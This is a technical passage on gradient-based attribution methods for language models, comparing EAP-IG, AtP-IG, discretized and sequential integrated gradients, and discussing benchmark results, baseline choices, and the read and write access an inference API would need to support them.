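Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation describes a similar method for whole layers, Internal Influence, which averages the gradients at a layer as the model's input moves from the baseline to the real one. EAP-IG multiplies such an average by the change in an activation. The result isn't an exact integrated gradient for the component, because the activations inside the model generally don't move in a straight line at constant speed when the embeddings do.

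Suppose a component's activation makes its whole change in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and stays put in the second half, where the gradient is 0. Its contribution was 2 per unit of change, but EAP-IG uses the average gradient, 1, and reports half of that. Conductance, another method in Captum, avoids this error by following the actual route of the activation:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{d a_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

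A caller can approximate this by reading both the activation and the gradient at every path point, then multiplying each gradient by the change in the activation since the previous point. The writes are the same as for EAP-IG. The scores of one layer still sum to F(x) − F(x′) only if every path from the input to the output passes through that layer.

### Overwriting one layer at a time

The other way to combine the two ideas is to interpolate the activations themselves. Hanna and colleagues attribute this version to Marks and colleagues (2024), and its formula is

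$$(a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x \mid a_u \leftarrow a'_u + \tfrac{k}{m}(a_u - a'_u)\big)}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v}$$

The model runs on the real prompt, the caller overwrites the output of u, and the server returns the gradient at the input of v. To score components instead of connections, the caller uses the gradient with respect to the overwritten output, and the method is again layer integrated gradients. The rule about layers that feed one another applies too, so the caller must process the embeddings, attention layers and MLPs in turn, with a separate set of runs for each. On the six tasks of Hanna and colleagues, this slower version found circuits about as good as EAP-IG's.

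AutoCircuit, a software framework by Miller and colleagues, has a shortcut that ignores the rule. Hanna and colleagues inferred from its code that the shortcut interpolates all components in the same run, each between its corrupted output and the output it computes in that run. In the small model above, halfway along the path, block 1's output is 1 and the stream is 2. Block 2 then computes 6, which the shortcut halves to 3, but the midpoint of block 2's own path is 4.5. Such errors build up over the layers of a real model, and the shortcut did worse than EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

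Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, applied the activation version to features. A feature here is one output of a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They call the method AtP-IG, attribution patching with integrated gradients. For a feature with activation f, a baseline of zero and K = 10, the formula as printed is

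$$\mathrm{AtP\text{-}IG} = f\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\frac{\partial F\big(x \mid f \leftarrow \tfrac{k}{K}f\big)}{\partial f}$$

The sum has eleven terms but is divided by ten, so with a constant gradient the score would come out 10 per cent too high. This may just be a slip in the notation, since the text calls it a mean. The error wouldn't change the ranking of the features, but it could change which ones pass Hanna and Mueller's fixed cut-off, which keeps every feature with an estimated effect above 0.1.

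Here the caller writes a feature, which isn't part of the model, but the server doesn't need the autoencoder. The autoencoder rebuilds the layer's activation as a = Wf + b, where f now holds all the features. The caller can scale the features locally, compute the resulting activation and send that. Since a depends linearly on f, the gradient for feature j is the dot product of column j of W with the gradient that the server returns for a. The rebuilt activation differs slightly from the real one, but the caller can add the difference back at every path point. So an API that supports layer integrated gradients also supports AtP-IG.

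Hanna and Mueller used integrated gradients on sentences with a temporary ambiguity, such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma as the next token means the politician signed the bill, while "was" means "the bill" starts a new clause. The scalar target was the difference between the probabilities of the two readings. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, 65 features passed the cut-off for this type of sentence and 155 for another type. The features were often interpretable, and many tracked grammatical roles such as the subject of a clause.

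The selected features didn't reproduce the model's behaviour well, however. On a scale where 1 means that they account exactly for the model's preference, the 65 features scored 3.48 and the 155 scored 0.20. Hanna and Mueller conclude that they had missed important features, and report that reaching a score near 1 takes many hundreds. These scores reflect the cut-off more than the gradients, but they show that features with high attributions aren't enough on their own to explain the behaviour fully.

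| Method | Overwritten | Gradients read at |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | nothing | every component's input, on the real prompt |
| EAP-IG | embeddings of the whole prompt | every component's input, at each path point |
| Activation version | outputs of one layer, layer after layer | the overwritten outputs, or the inputs of later components |
| AtP-IG | activations rebuilt from scaled features | the overwritten activations |

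A server that accepts embeddings but no internal activations can therefore support EAP-IG if it returns gradients from inside the model. It can't support AtP-IG or layer integrated gradients in the middle of the model.

### What a single gradient loses

In tests by Hanna and colleagues, EAP-IG never did worse than plain EAP with the same scalar target, but its advantage varied a lot between tasks. When the task was to name the country of a given capital, its circuits were more faithful by at least 0.2 at every circuit size, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit performs like the full model. When the task was to complete a range of years, the gain was about 0.1. On two other tasks, including one that involved working out which of two named people receives something, both methods found less faithful circuits than real activation patching did.

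A single gradient failed most clearly on subject-verb agreement. Plain EAP gave too low a score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the task depends on. Many of the attention heads it selected had no incoming connection in the circuit. After Hanna and colleagues removed these dead ends, the circuits with 100 and 200 connections were empty. Even the circuit with just under 1,000 connections was completely unfaithful.

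These experiments used GPT-2 small, with some checks on two models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods more widely. Its benchmark covers four open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: identifying the recipient in a sentence (IOI), two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours (MCQA), and school science questions (ARC, in an easy and a challenge set). Each prompt is paired with a fixed counterfactual prompt. In IOI, for instance, a third name replaces the second mention of the giver.

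A method scores all the connections, and its highest-scoring ones form circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model to the whole of it. Mueller and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit with activations from the counterfactual prompt and compute

$$f = \frac{M(\text{circuit}) - M(\text{empty})}{M(\text{model}) - M(\text{empty})}$$

where M is the difference between the logits of the correct and the counterfactual answer. Two measures summarise f over all the sizes. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the average distance of f from 1, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the average of f itself, and higher is better. CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out the components working against the correct answer may favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7 and a CPR of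 about 0.3.

"Inputs" in the following table is EAP-IG as Hanna and colleagues defined it, and "act." is the activation version. Both use five steps.

| Task and model | CMD: EAP | CMD: inputs | CMD: act. | CPR: EAP | CPR: inputs | CPR: act. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
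| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 |
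| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs performs best on average. The CPR results strongly support this, since it beats plain EAP in all eleven rows and in nine of eleven on a separate, private test set. The CMD evidence is much weaker, with four wins, four ties and three losses against plain EAP. Average CMD falls only from 0.075 to 0.068, and most of that drop comes from one row, IOI on Qwen. The activation version has the lowest or joint lowest CMD in seven rows, but does badly on the ARC questions with Llama.

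Mueller and colleagues trained a fifth model to contain a known circuit, so each method's scores can be checked against it directly. They measured how well the scores separate the circuit's connections from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The version that overwrites activations reached 0.81, compared with 0.73 for plain EAP and 0.71 for EAP-IG-inputs, which moves the embeddings.

Path points helped more consistently when the methods scored individual neurons instead of connections. They improved CMD in ten of the eleven combinations, and on the model with the known circuit they raised the separation from 0.30 to 0.62. But neuron-level circuits were still far worse than connection-level ones, with CMDs mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 even with path points.

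These results don't directly measure how accurate the scores are. On IOI with Qwen, activation patching of every connection, which has no approximation error, led to a CMD of 0.49, against 0.15 for plain EAP. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effects of patching connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. The benchmark also omits a method that averages the gradients at the two real prompts, which did nearly as well as EAP-IG in Hanna and colleagues' tests. Some of EAP-IG's gain over plain EAP may therefore come from using a second gradient rather than from the points in between.

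In 2026, Li and Subramani extracted EAP-IG circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For five of the tasks, removing the circuit clearly hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and make-up. But removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits of two different tasks shared more than half of their combined components, largely the same MLPs. At this level of detail, EAP-IG seems to find the components that the model needs for almost any task.

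Circuits of individual neurons were specific to their task but varied from prompt to prompt. At the median, only about 4 per cent of the neurons in a single prompt's circuit also belonged to the circuit for the whole task. Anyone looking for task-specific mechanisms would therefore want gradients for single neurons and single prompts, which a server that returned only one total per component would not provide.

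Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) question in *Beyond Patching* whether finding circuits requires a path. Their method runs a model on several paraphrases of each prompt, averages the gradients for that prompt, and looks for directions that the gradients of different prompts share. It then ranks heads and MLP weight matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. It uses no corrupted prompts and overwrites nothing while computing the ranking. They report results comparable to or better than the EAP methods on twelve tasks, though only on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

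If this holds for larger models, a read-only caller could rank components fairly well. But the method uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, which an API for activation gradients doesn't return and which a closed provider may be less willing to give out. The method also only ranks components, and doesn't give them scores that add up to a change in the output. To test the ranking, Zhang and colleagues replace the activations of the top components with corrupted ones, which requires write access.

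## Do discretized paths remove the need to write embeddings?

Despite its name, discretized integrated gradients (DIG) still requires write access to embeddings. It moves the path points closer to real words, but the points still match no token, so the caller has to send them as vectors. A path that ran only through real words would not need write access, because every point on it would be an ordinary prompt.

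### The complaint about straight lines

Sanyal and Ren (2021) proposed the method in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* because points on the ordinary path, such as the one halfway between a word and the baseline, may be far from every embedding the model processed in training. They argue that gradients at such points can be a poor guide to how the model treats text.

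Token embeddings are far apart. *LLaCO* (2026) reports that the average cosine between two tokens' embeddings is between 0.016 and 0.030, depending on the model, and that at least 94.8 per cent of pairs have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. The embeddings of two random tokens are therefore nearly at a right angle. If both have length r, the midpoint between them is 0.71r from each, and 1.22r from any third embedding of that length at a right angle to both.

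Being far from any word's embedding isn't necessarily harmful, and the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues tracked a Llama 3.2 model's gradients along the path from a baseline of zeros to a real sentence. One per cent of the way along, the gradient was overwhelmingly concentrated on the earliest tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to attend to the first tokens regardless of their content. The gradients there were also large, so this stretch dominated the average and obscured "Columbia", the word that seemed to matter most for the prediction. Further along, function words such as "and" often scored highest. However, this is a single example, and they scored each token by the length of its attribution vector, so positive and negative contributions couldn't cancel.

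Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, found more orderly behaviour between words. They put a blend of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" into a question. As the blend changed, Llama 3's answer to whether the fruit is red moved smoothly between yes and no, and the model treated every blend as a fruit. But when they asked for the fruit's most common colour, the top answer for some blends was green, which was not the top answer for either word alone. So a model can interpret a point on the path coherently and still give an answer that it gives at neither end. Blending two fruits at one position is also a much milder change than fading a whole prompt towards zero.

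### How DIG builds its path

DIG keeps the ordinary gradient but lets the path bend. For number i in the embeddings, the score is

$$\mathrm{DIG}_i \approx \sum_{k}\frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big)$$

where x¹, x², … are the path points from baseline to input. Each gradient counts in proportion to the distance to the next point. On a straight line with m equal steps, every such increment is (x_i − x′_i)/m, and the formula becomes the ordinary sum for integrated gradients.

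Sanyal and Ren also require the path to be monotonic, meaning that each number in the embedding may only move from its baseline value towards its input value. A straight line always satisfies this, but a route through real words almost never does, so DIG has to adjust the embeddings of the words it finds.

It builds the path backwards, starting from the input word w and working towards the baseline w′:

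1. Look up the K nearest neighbours of w in the embedding table.
2. Pick one of them as the anchor, a.
3. Adjust the anchor so that it satisfies the condition (Sanyal and Ren call this step Monotonize). Any number a_j that lies between w′_j and w_j stays as it is. Any other becomes w_j − (w_j − w′_j)/m, which is one m-th of the way from the word to the baseline.
4. Use the adjusted vector as the next path point, and search again from the anchor.

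In an example with two-number embeddings and m = 4, the word is (1.0, 0.8), the baseline is (0, 0) and the anchor is (0.6, 1.1). The anchor's first number, 0.6, lies between 0 and 1.0, so Monotonize keeps it. The second, 1.1, is above 0.8, so Monotonize replaces it with 0.8 − 0.8/4 = 0.6. The path point is therefore (0.6, 0.6), which is not the embedding of any word.

Sanyal and Ren offer two rules for picking the anchor. MaxCount picks the neighbour with the most numbers already in range. Greedy applies Monotonize to every neighbour and picks the one that moves least. Suppose the word has a second neighbour at (1.05, 0.85). Both of its numbers are out of range, and Monotonize moves it by 0.39, to (0.75, 0.6). The first neighbour, at (0.6, 1.1), has one number in range but moves by 0.5. MaxCount would pick the first neighbour, and Greedy would pick the second.

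Sanyal and Ren write that the anchor becomes the new w in the next round. If Monotonize also used the anchor as its upper limit, the second number could rise from 0.6 back to as much as 1.1. To keep the path monotonic, an implementation has to compare each new anchor with the previous adjusted point.

### Why the caller still writes, and what else DIG needs

Monotonize will practically never leave an anchor unchanged, because each embedding has thousands of numbers and all of them would have to be in range. If the baseline is zero, a number is in range only if it has the same sign as the word's number and is smaller in size. For an unrelated word whose numbers follow a similar, symmetric distribution, about one number in four meets both conditions.

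Sanyal and Ren measure the word-approximation error, which is the average distance from a path point to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. An error of zero would mean that every point is a word's embedding. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, DIG cut the error by between 18 and 43 per cent compared with the straight line, but they acknowledge that it stayed well above zero.

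DIG therefore needs the same write access as integrated gradients, and it also needs the embedding table for the neighbour search. For 100,000 tokens with 4,000 numbers each, the table holds 400 million numbers, or 800 megabytes in a 16-bit format. The table is part of the model's weights, which a closed provider may not want to release. But a provider that lets callers read the embeddings of their own prompts has in effect released the table, because 100 prompts, each with 1,000 new tokens, would cover the whole vocabulary.

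Alternatively, the server could run the neighbour search and Monotonize, and return only the scores. The embeddings would stay private, but the server would still have to run the model on vectors that match no token, and callers could use only the paths the provider had programmed. The search doesn't use the model's output, so the whole path is known before the first gradient is computed.

### What DIG gained on BERT-era classifiers

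Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller than today's chat models and read a whole sentence at once to classify it. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class after one removes the highest-scoring fifth of the words, so higher is better. These are the results on SST2, with a padding token as the baseline:

| Method | Comprehensiveness: DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT | Word-approximation error: DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
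|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.112 | 0.085 | 0.168 | – | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.237 | 0.344 | 0.669 | 0.302 |
| DIG, Greedy | 0.310 | 0.218 | 0.292 | 0.229 | 0.460 | 0.249 |
| DIG, MaxCount | 0.307 | 0.227 | 0.272 | 0.227 | 0.439 | 0.173 |

DIG did clearly better than integrated gradients on DistilBERT and BERT, and about the same on RoBERTa. On longer film reviews from IMDB, integrated gradients beat DIG on RoBERTa.

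Closeness to real words probably does not explain the gains. In one control, Sanyal and Ren picked the anchor at random from the entire vocabulary and applied Monotonize as usual. Measured by the fall in the log-probability of the predicted class, this achieved about 90 per cent of DIG's improvement over the straight line for DistilBERT on IMDB, and about 65 per cent on a third set of reviews. So the neighbour search, which requires the table, seems to contribute the smaller part of the improvement. Sanyal and Ren report an average correlation of 0.32 between the log-probability measure and the word-approximation error, but each correlation uses only three methods, and those for RoBERTa range from −0.68 to 0.22.

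DIG also makes the completeness check harder to use. When Sanyal and Ren increased the number of path points from 10 to 300 on DistilBERT, the average completeness gap for integrated gradients fell from 8.1 to 0.7 per cent. With DIG, the same increase raised the gap from 2.3 to 11.0 per cent, because more points send the search through more words, which lengthens the path instead of dividing it more finely. To reduce the gap, they insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points, but these midpoints aren't words either. Three rounds of this reduced the gap from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent and increased the number of points from 30 to 233.

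### Uniform DIG

The anchor search does not ensure that the points are evenly spaced between word and baseline, so a single step can cover much of the distance. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) therefore starts from the straight line. It places equally spaced points on the line, finds the words nearest each point, picks an anchor with Greedy or MaxCount, and applies Monotonize as in DIG. The resulting path stays near the line but bends towards real words.

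The access requirements hardly change. Monotonize still produces vectors that match no token. The neighbour search now begins at an arbitrary vector instead of a word, so a server that only listed each token's neighbours would not be enough.

The more even path reduced the completeness gap. Across eight tests on BERT and DistilBERT, the median gap ranged from 15 to 31 per cent for Uniform DIG and from 30 to 110 per cent for DIG. Both ranges are far above the 5 per cent that Sanyal and Ren treat as acceptable. Sanyal and Ren had reported an average gap of 4.9 per cent for DIG on DistilBERT and SST2, but Sinha Roy and Kundu found a median of 33 per cent for the same model and dataset, so the result apparently depends a lot on the settings.

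Uniform DIG also had higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients on SST2, 0.389 against 0.248 on DistilBERT and 0.293 against 0.237 on BERT. But Sinha Roy and Kundu also changed the baseline from a padding token to BERT's mask token, and their figures for integrated gradients are the same as Sanyal and Ren's with padding. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, had already run plain integrated gradients with the mask baseline on SST2 and got higher scores than Uniform DIG, 0.445 on DistilBERT and 0.345 on BERT. The experiments may differ in other ways, but the baseline could easily account for the whole improvement.

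In Enguehard's comparison, DIG performed better than integrated gradients on SST2 with the padding baseline but worse on all three models with the mask baseline. He concludes that the discreteness of the embedding space may matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

### Sequential integrated gradients

Enguehard's objection to the usual path is that all the words fade at once, so the sentence in the middle may mean something quite different or nothing at all. DIG has the same problem, because each word follows its own route regardless of the others. His alternative, sequential integrated gradients, moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. Write x̄⁽ᵗ⁾ for the real prompt with only word t replaced by the baseline token. The score for number j in that word's embedding is

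$$\mathrm{SIG}_{tj} = (x_{tj} - x'_{tj})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^{(t)} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^{(t)})\big)}{\partial x_{tj}}\,d\alpha$$

The caller sums over j to get one score for the word, repeats the calculation for every other word, and divides all the scores by a common factor. Each word has its own path, a straight line between two embeddings, so the method as published requires both write and gradient access.

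But for word scores, one can skip the path altogether. Only one token differs between its two ends, as with the France and Italy prompts, so the word's score is the whole change in output:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{tj} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{(t)})$$

If the baseline is a token, the caller can measure this change by replacing the word with the baseline token, a method usually called occlusion. For a prompt of 200 tokens, 201 forward passes give every score exactly, without writing embeddings or computing gradients. The integral adds only a breakdown of each score by embedding dimension, which the method then sums into a single number.

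The scores no longer add up to F(x) − F(x′). For min(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), setting either number to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 although the total change is only 1. If a review contains two words that are each enough for a positive rating, removing either one changes nothing, so both score 0.

On SST2, sequential integrated gradients had the highest comprehensiveness of any method Enguehard tested: 0.473 on DistilBERT, 0.440 on RoBERTa and 0.392 on BERT. This isn't surprising, since comprehensiveness and the sequential integrated gradients score both measure the effect of removing words.

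### Tests on decoder models

Current chat models are decoders, which predict the next token from the tokens before it. Neither DIG nor Uniform DIG appears to have a published test on these models. Liu and colleagues cite DIG, but the only path method they test is plain integrated gradients. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), notes that researchers have mostly applied gradient-based explanations of text to models like BERT.

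Sequential integrated gradients does have one such test, on somewhat older decoders. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) applied the method to six Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They randomly blanked out parts of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's score and measured how the model's prediction changed. In the following averages, 0 matches random scores, and higher is better.

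| Method | Factual completions | Long-range agreement | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |

The sequential version did worse than plain integrated gradients for every model on the first two tasks, but better for five of the six models on the third. (On long-range agreement, most methods have identical figures for the two Gemma models, which looks like a copying error.) So its success on BERT doesn't carry over reliably.

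Occlusion scored higher than the sequential version on all three tasks, even though the two should agree if they use the same replacement and scalar target, and enough path points. The difference presumably comes from one of these choices or from how the software combines the numbers within an embedding. In any case, a caller who wants such scores has little reason to ask for gradients.

### Paths made only of real tokens

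Sanyal and Ren point out that the word-approximation error would be zero if every path point came from the vocabulary. If the baseline is also a token, read-only gradients would then be enough, along with the embeddings of the tokens on the path, which are needed to compute the increments.

Approximating an integral requires the steps along the path to shrink as points are added, but the steps between tokens stay large. Two tokens whose embeddings have length r and are at right angles are 1.41r apart. A path from one to the other through nine unrelated tokens has ten steps of about 1.41r, each as long as the direct jump, so the extra points only make the path longer. *LLaCO* found a few closer neighbours, but even at a cosine of 0.5 the distance is r.

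Monotonicity is also lost, because Monotonize is the step that moved the points off the vocabulary. Enguehard shows that the sum doesn't need monotonicity, although Sanyal and Ren thought it did. The integral of a gradient along any path, including one that doubles back, equals the difference between the function's values at the two ends.

A model with a single token position, one-number embeddings and F = e² shows what goes wrong. The baseline token is at 0, the input token is at 1, and the only other token is at 2. F rises from 0 to 1, so the correct score is 1. Along the route 0 → 2 → 1, DIG's sum is

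$$0\times 2 + 4\times(-1) = -4$$

If the caller divides each of the two jumps into 100 small steps, the sum becomes 3.96 − 3.01 = 0.95. The detour doesn't distort the total when the steps are short. But the 198 extra points aren't tokens, so the caller needs write access to use them.

Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each jump would give exactly 1 here, but averaging doesn't work in general. For the earlier function F_B, any route through real tokens gives scores of (1, 1) and a completeness gap of zero, while integrated gradients gives (2, 0).

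With several tokens, a detour can also distort how the total is divided, even when the integrals are exact. Let F = e₁e₂, again with tokens at 0, 1 and 2, and take a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). First e₁ goes from 0 to 2, which leaves F at 0 because e₂ is still 0. Then e₂ goes from 0 to 1, and F rises by 2. Finally e₁ returns from 2 to 1, and F falls by 1. The scores, −1 for token 1 and 2 for token 2, sum to the correct total of 1, but token 1's score is negative even though raising e₁ never lowers F at any of these prompts. The straight path gives each token ½.

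The caller can find those changes of 0, 2 and −1 without gradients by running the model on the four prompts. The caller also has no reason to visit other words on the way, since each token can switch directly from its baseline to its input value. Averaging each token's change over different orders is the Shapley-Shubik method again.

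## Which baselines must an API accept?

An attribution explains the change in output between a baseline and the actual input, so the scores depend on the baseline. For example, if F = e₁e₂ and both tokens are at 1, a baseline of (0, 0) gives each token a score of ½. A baseline of (1, 0) gives the first token 0 and the second 1, because only the second one changes. Both results are correct, since each explains the change from its own baseline.

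A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, however much the model relies on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar. A patient with a level of 0 would be in mortal danger, but with a baseline of 0 the method gives that patient's blood sugar no importance. A token in a prompt also scores zero if the baseline has the same token at that position.

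Callers who compute the path points and send them as embeddings can use any baseline. If the server builds the path, the request has to specify the baseline, and what the API must support depends on the baseline.

### What the request has to contain

| Baseline | What the real prompt is compared with | What the request must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | no embedding at all | a free vector, or an option for zeros |
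| Padding, unknown or mask token | a filler token at each position | token ids |
| Mean embedding | an average token | a free vector, or an option for the mean |
| Counterfactual prompt | one other prompt | token ids, as many as in the real prompt |
| Sample of reference prompts | typical prompts | several lists of token ids |
| Layer activation | the same layer in another run | a stored activation, or a free vector |

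Token ids are enough to specify several of these baselines, but the server still has to run the model on the vectors in between.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector as the baseline for text. They argue that training gives unimportant words small embeddings, so the zero vector represents a word with no importance, although they concede that it isn't a valid input. The zero vector is different from token id 0. For one of its methods, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses a baseline with every token id set to 0, which is the unknown token in Llama-2 and an exclamation mark in Phi-2, two of the paper's models. An API that accepts "0" as a baseline should specify whether it means the zero vector or token id 0.

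Sources disagree about what the padding token's embedding contains. Enguehard describes it as an untrained vector of zeros, while Sinha Roy and Kundu suspect that training changes it. In BERT it is apparently not zero, because *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports very different results for padding and zero baselines. The attention mask normally excludes padded positions from attention. If the server masked the padding baseline this way, those positions would be excluded at one end of the path and have to be included again somewhere along it. The server should therefore use the real prompt's mask along the whole path.

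The **mean** baseline is the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, so a caller needs the whole embedding table to compute it. A provider that keeps the table private could compute the mean once and offer it as an option.

**Counterfactual prompts** let the caller ask the most specific questions, such as why the model answered differently when one name changed. EAP-IG uses them to find circuits. The two prompts need the same number of tokens, and forcing a match can change the question being asked. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributes a measure of a model's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, to the words of medical questions. In one case, adding a test result to the question lowered the uncertainty by 0.479. To use the question without the result as a baseline, *XU-RS* aligned its matching text with the longer prompt and padded the gaps. Compared with this adjusted baseline,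 the full question's uncertainty was 0.003 higher. Over four such cases, the adjustment shifted the difference by between 0.20 and 0.54. A server that silently pads or truncates a baseline can therefore explain a different comparison from the one the caller asked for, so it would be safer to reject unequal lengths.

**Samples of prompts.** Expected gradients averages over many baselines:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right]$$

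Each sample combines a random reference prompt x′ with a random position α on its path. Running a full path for every reference would multiply the computation. Achara and colleagues used 256 training questions as references for one model and three collections of 1,024 for another.

Using the mean of the reference embeddings as a single baseline gives a different answer from averaging the attributions computed from each reference. Let F(e) = e², with an input of 2 and references at −1 and 1. F rises by 3 from either reference, so the averaged attribution is 3. The mean of the references is 0, and F rises by 4 from there. An API that offers only the mean embedding therefore can't replace one that accepts several prompts.

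**Activations from another run.** For layer integrated gradients, Aswal and Hudelot take the baseline activation from a second run in which they mask the prompt but keep the text generated so far. The generated tokens have the same embeddings in both runs, but their activations may differ deeper in the model because they attend to different prompts. The generated tokens can therefore receive part of the attribution.

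Some methods use baselines that no ordinary run produces at the layer where they are applied. *AxBench* (2025), which compares methods for detecting and steering concepts in models, attributes to internal activations but uses the embedding of a single space character as the baseline. *LIG* (2026), which traces how tokens influence one another within a layer, uses one token's activation as the baseline for the others. Its baseline for the MLP is the output that attention produces when given these baseline activations. The caller therefore has to overwrite one component, read the result and use it as the baseline for another.

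A caller with read and write access can use an activation from another run as a baseline by reading it and sending it back. A provider that doesn't want to disclose activations could keep them on the server and return a label for the caller to use in later requests. This would work for baselines from other runs, but not for a vector the caller constructs.

### Decoder-only models

BERT was trained to fill in mask tokens, so a mask is a fairly natural way to represent a missing word. Most chat models never had this training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask baseline for a diffusion language model, which does learn to fill in masks, and argues that ordinary decoders have no equivalent. Ordinary decoders never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information. Even the diffusion model was trained only on the two ends of the path from mask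 to word, although the paper calls it "a path of states the model was trained on". The blends in between are as unfamiliar to a diffusion model as to any other.

Researchers use various baselines on decoders because there is no obvious choice. Enguehard suggests padding for GPT-2, and *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* uses Captum's default baseline for integrated gradients. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a zero vector, with only five path points.

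The zero vector has a further problem in Llama and many similar decoders. Each layer divides a token's vector by √(s + ε) before reading it, where s is the average of its squared numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A shrunken vector therefore looks almost the same to the layer until it is about as small as √ε. For an embedding of one number, the operation is

$$F(e) = \frac{e}{\sqrt{e^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

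With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a path from 0 to 1, F reaches 0.995 in the first hundredth of the path and then stays almost flat. Fifty evenly spaced points give a score of 0.003 instead of the correct 1. The effect is less extreme in real decoders, because the residual stream also carries the vector at its original size, and some models' embeddings aren't much larger than √ε.

This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found large gradients near zero. Achara and colleagues also had the most trouble with the zero baseline. In their four cases, the median completeness gap was 0.64 with zeros, 0.07 with training prompts and 0.01 with the aligned counterfactual. A gap of 0.64 is large for a quantity that can only vary between 0 and 1.

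Real text is the most natural alternative. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* compares two kinds of altered text, one with some words rewritten by another model and one with those words replaced by a mask token. A detector classified 93 to 99 per cent of the masked texts as unlike the model's usual input in three of the six test settings, and at most 0.5 per cent in the other three. It generally classified the rewritten texts as normal. The paper tests replacements for evaluating attributions rather than baselines for computing them, but a prompt full of mask tokens is probably at least as unusual for a decoder as these partly masked texts.

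### Fixed tokens and the output at the baseline

A baseline usually shouldn't replace every token. BERT's input begins and ends with special markers, and Bastings and colleagues keep the markers' embeddings when they replace all the other words. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) does the same and also keeps any padding. Keeping these tokens fixed preserves the layout the model expects. It also gives them a score of zero, so the whole change in the model's output is attributed to the words being studied.

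For a chat model, the equivalent baseline would keep the start-of-text token and the markers that separate speakers' turns. This might also stop the earliest tokens from dominating the scores, as they did in Liu and colleagues' example. A caller might also want to keep the operator's instructions fixed and score only the user's message. An API should therefore let callers set the baseline separately for each position.

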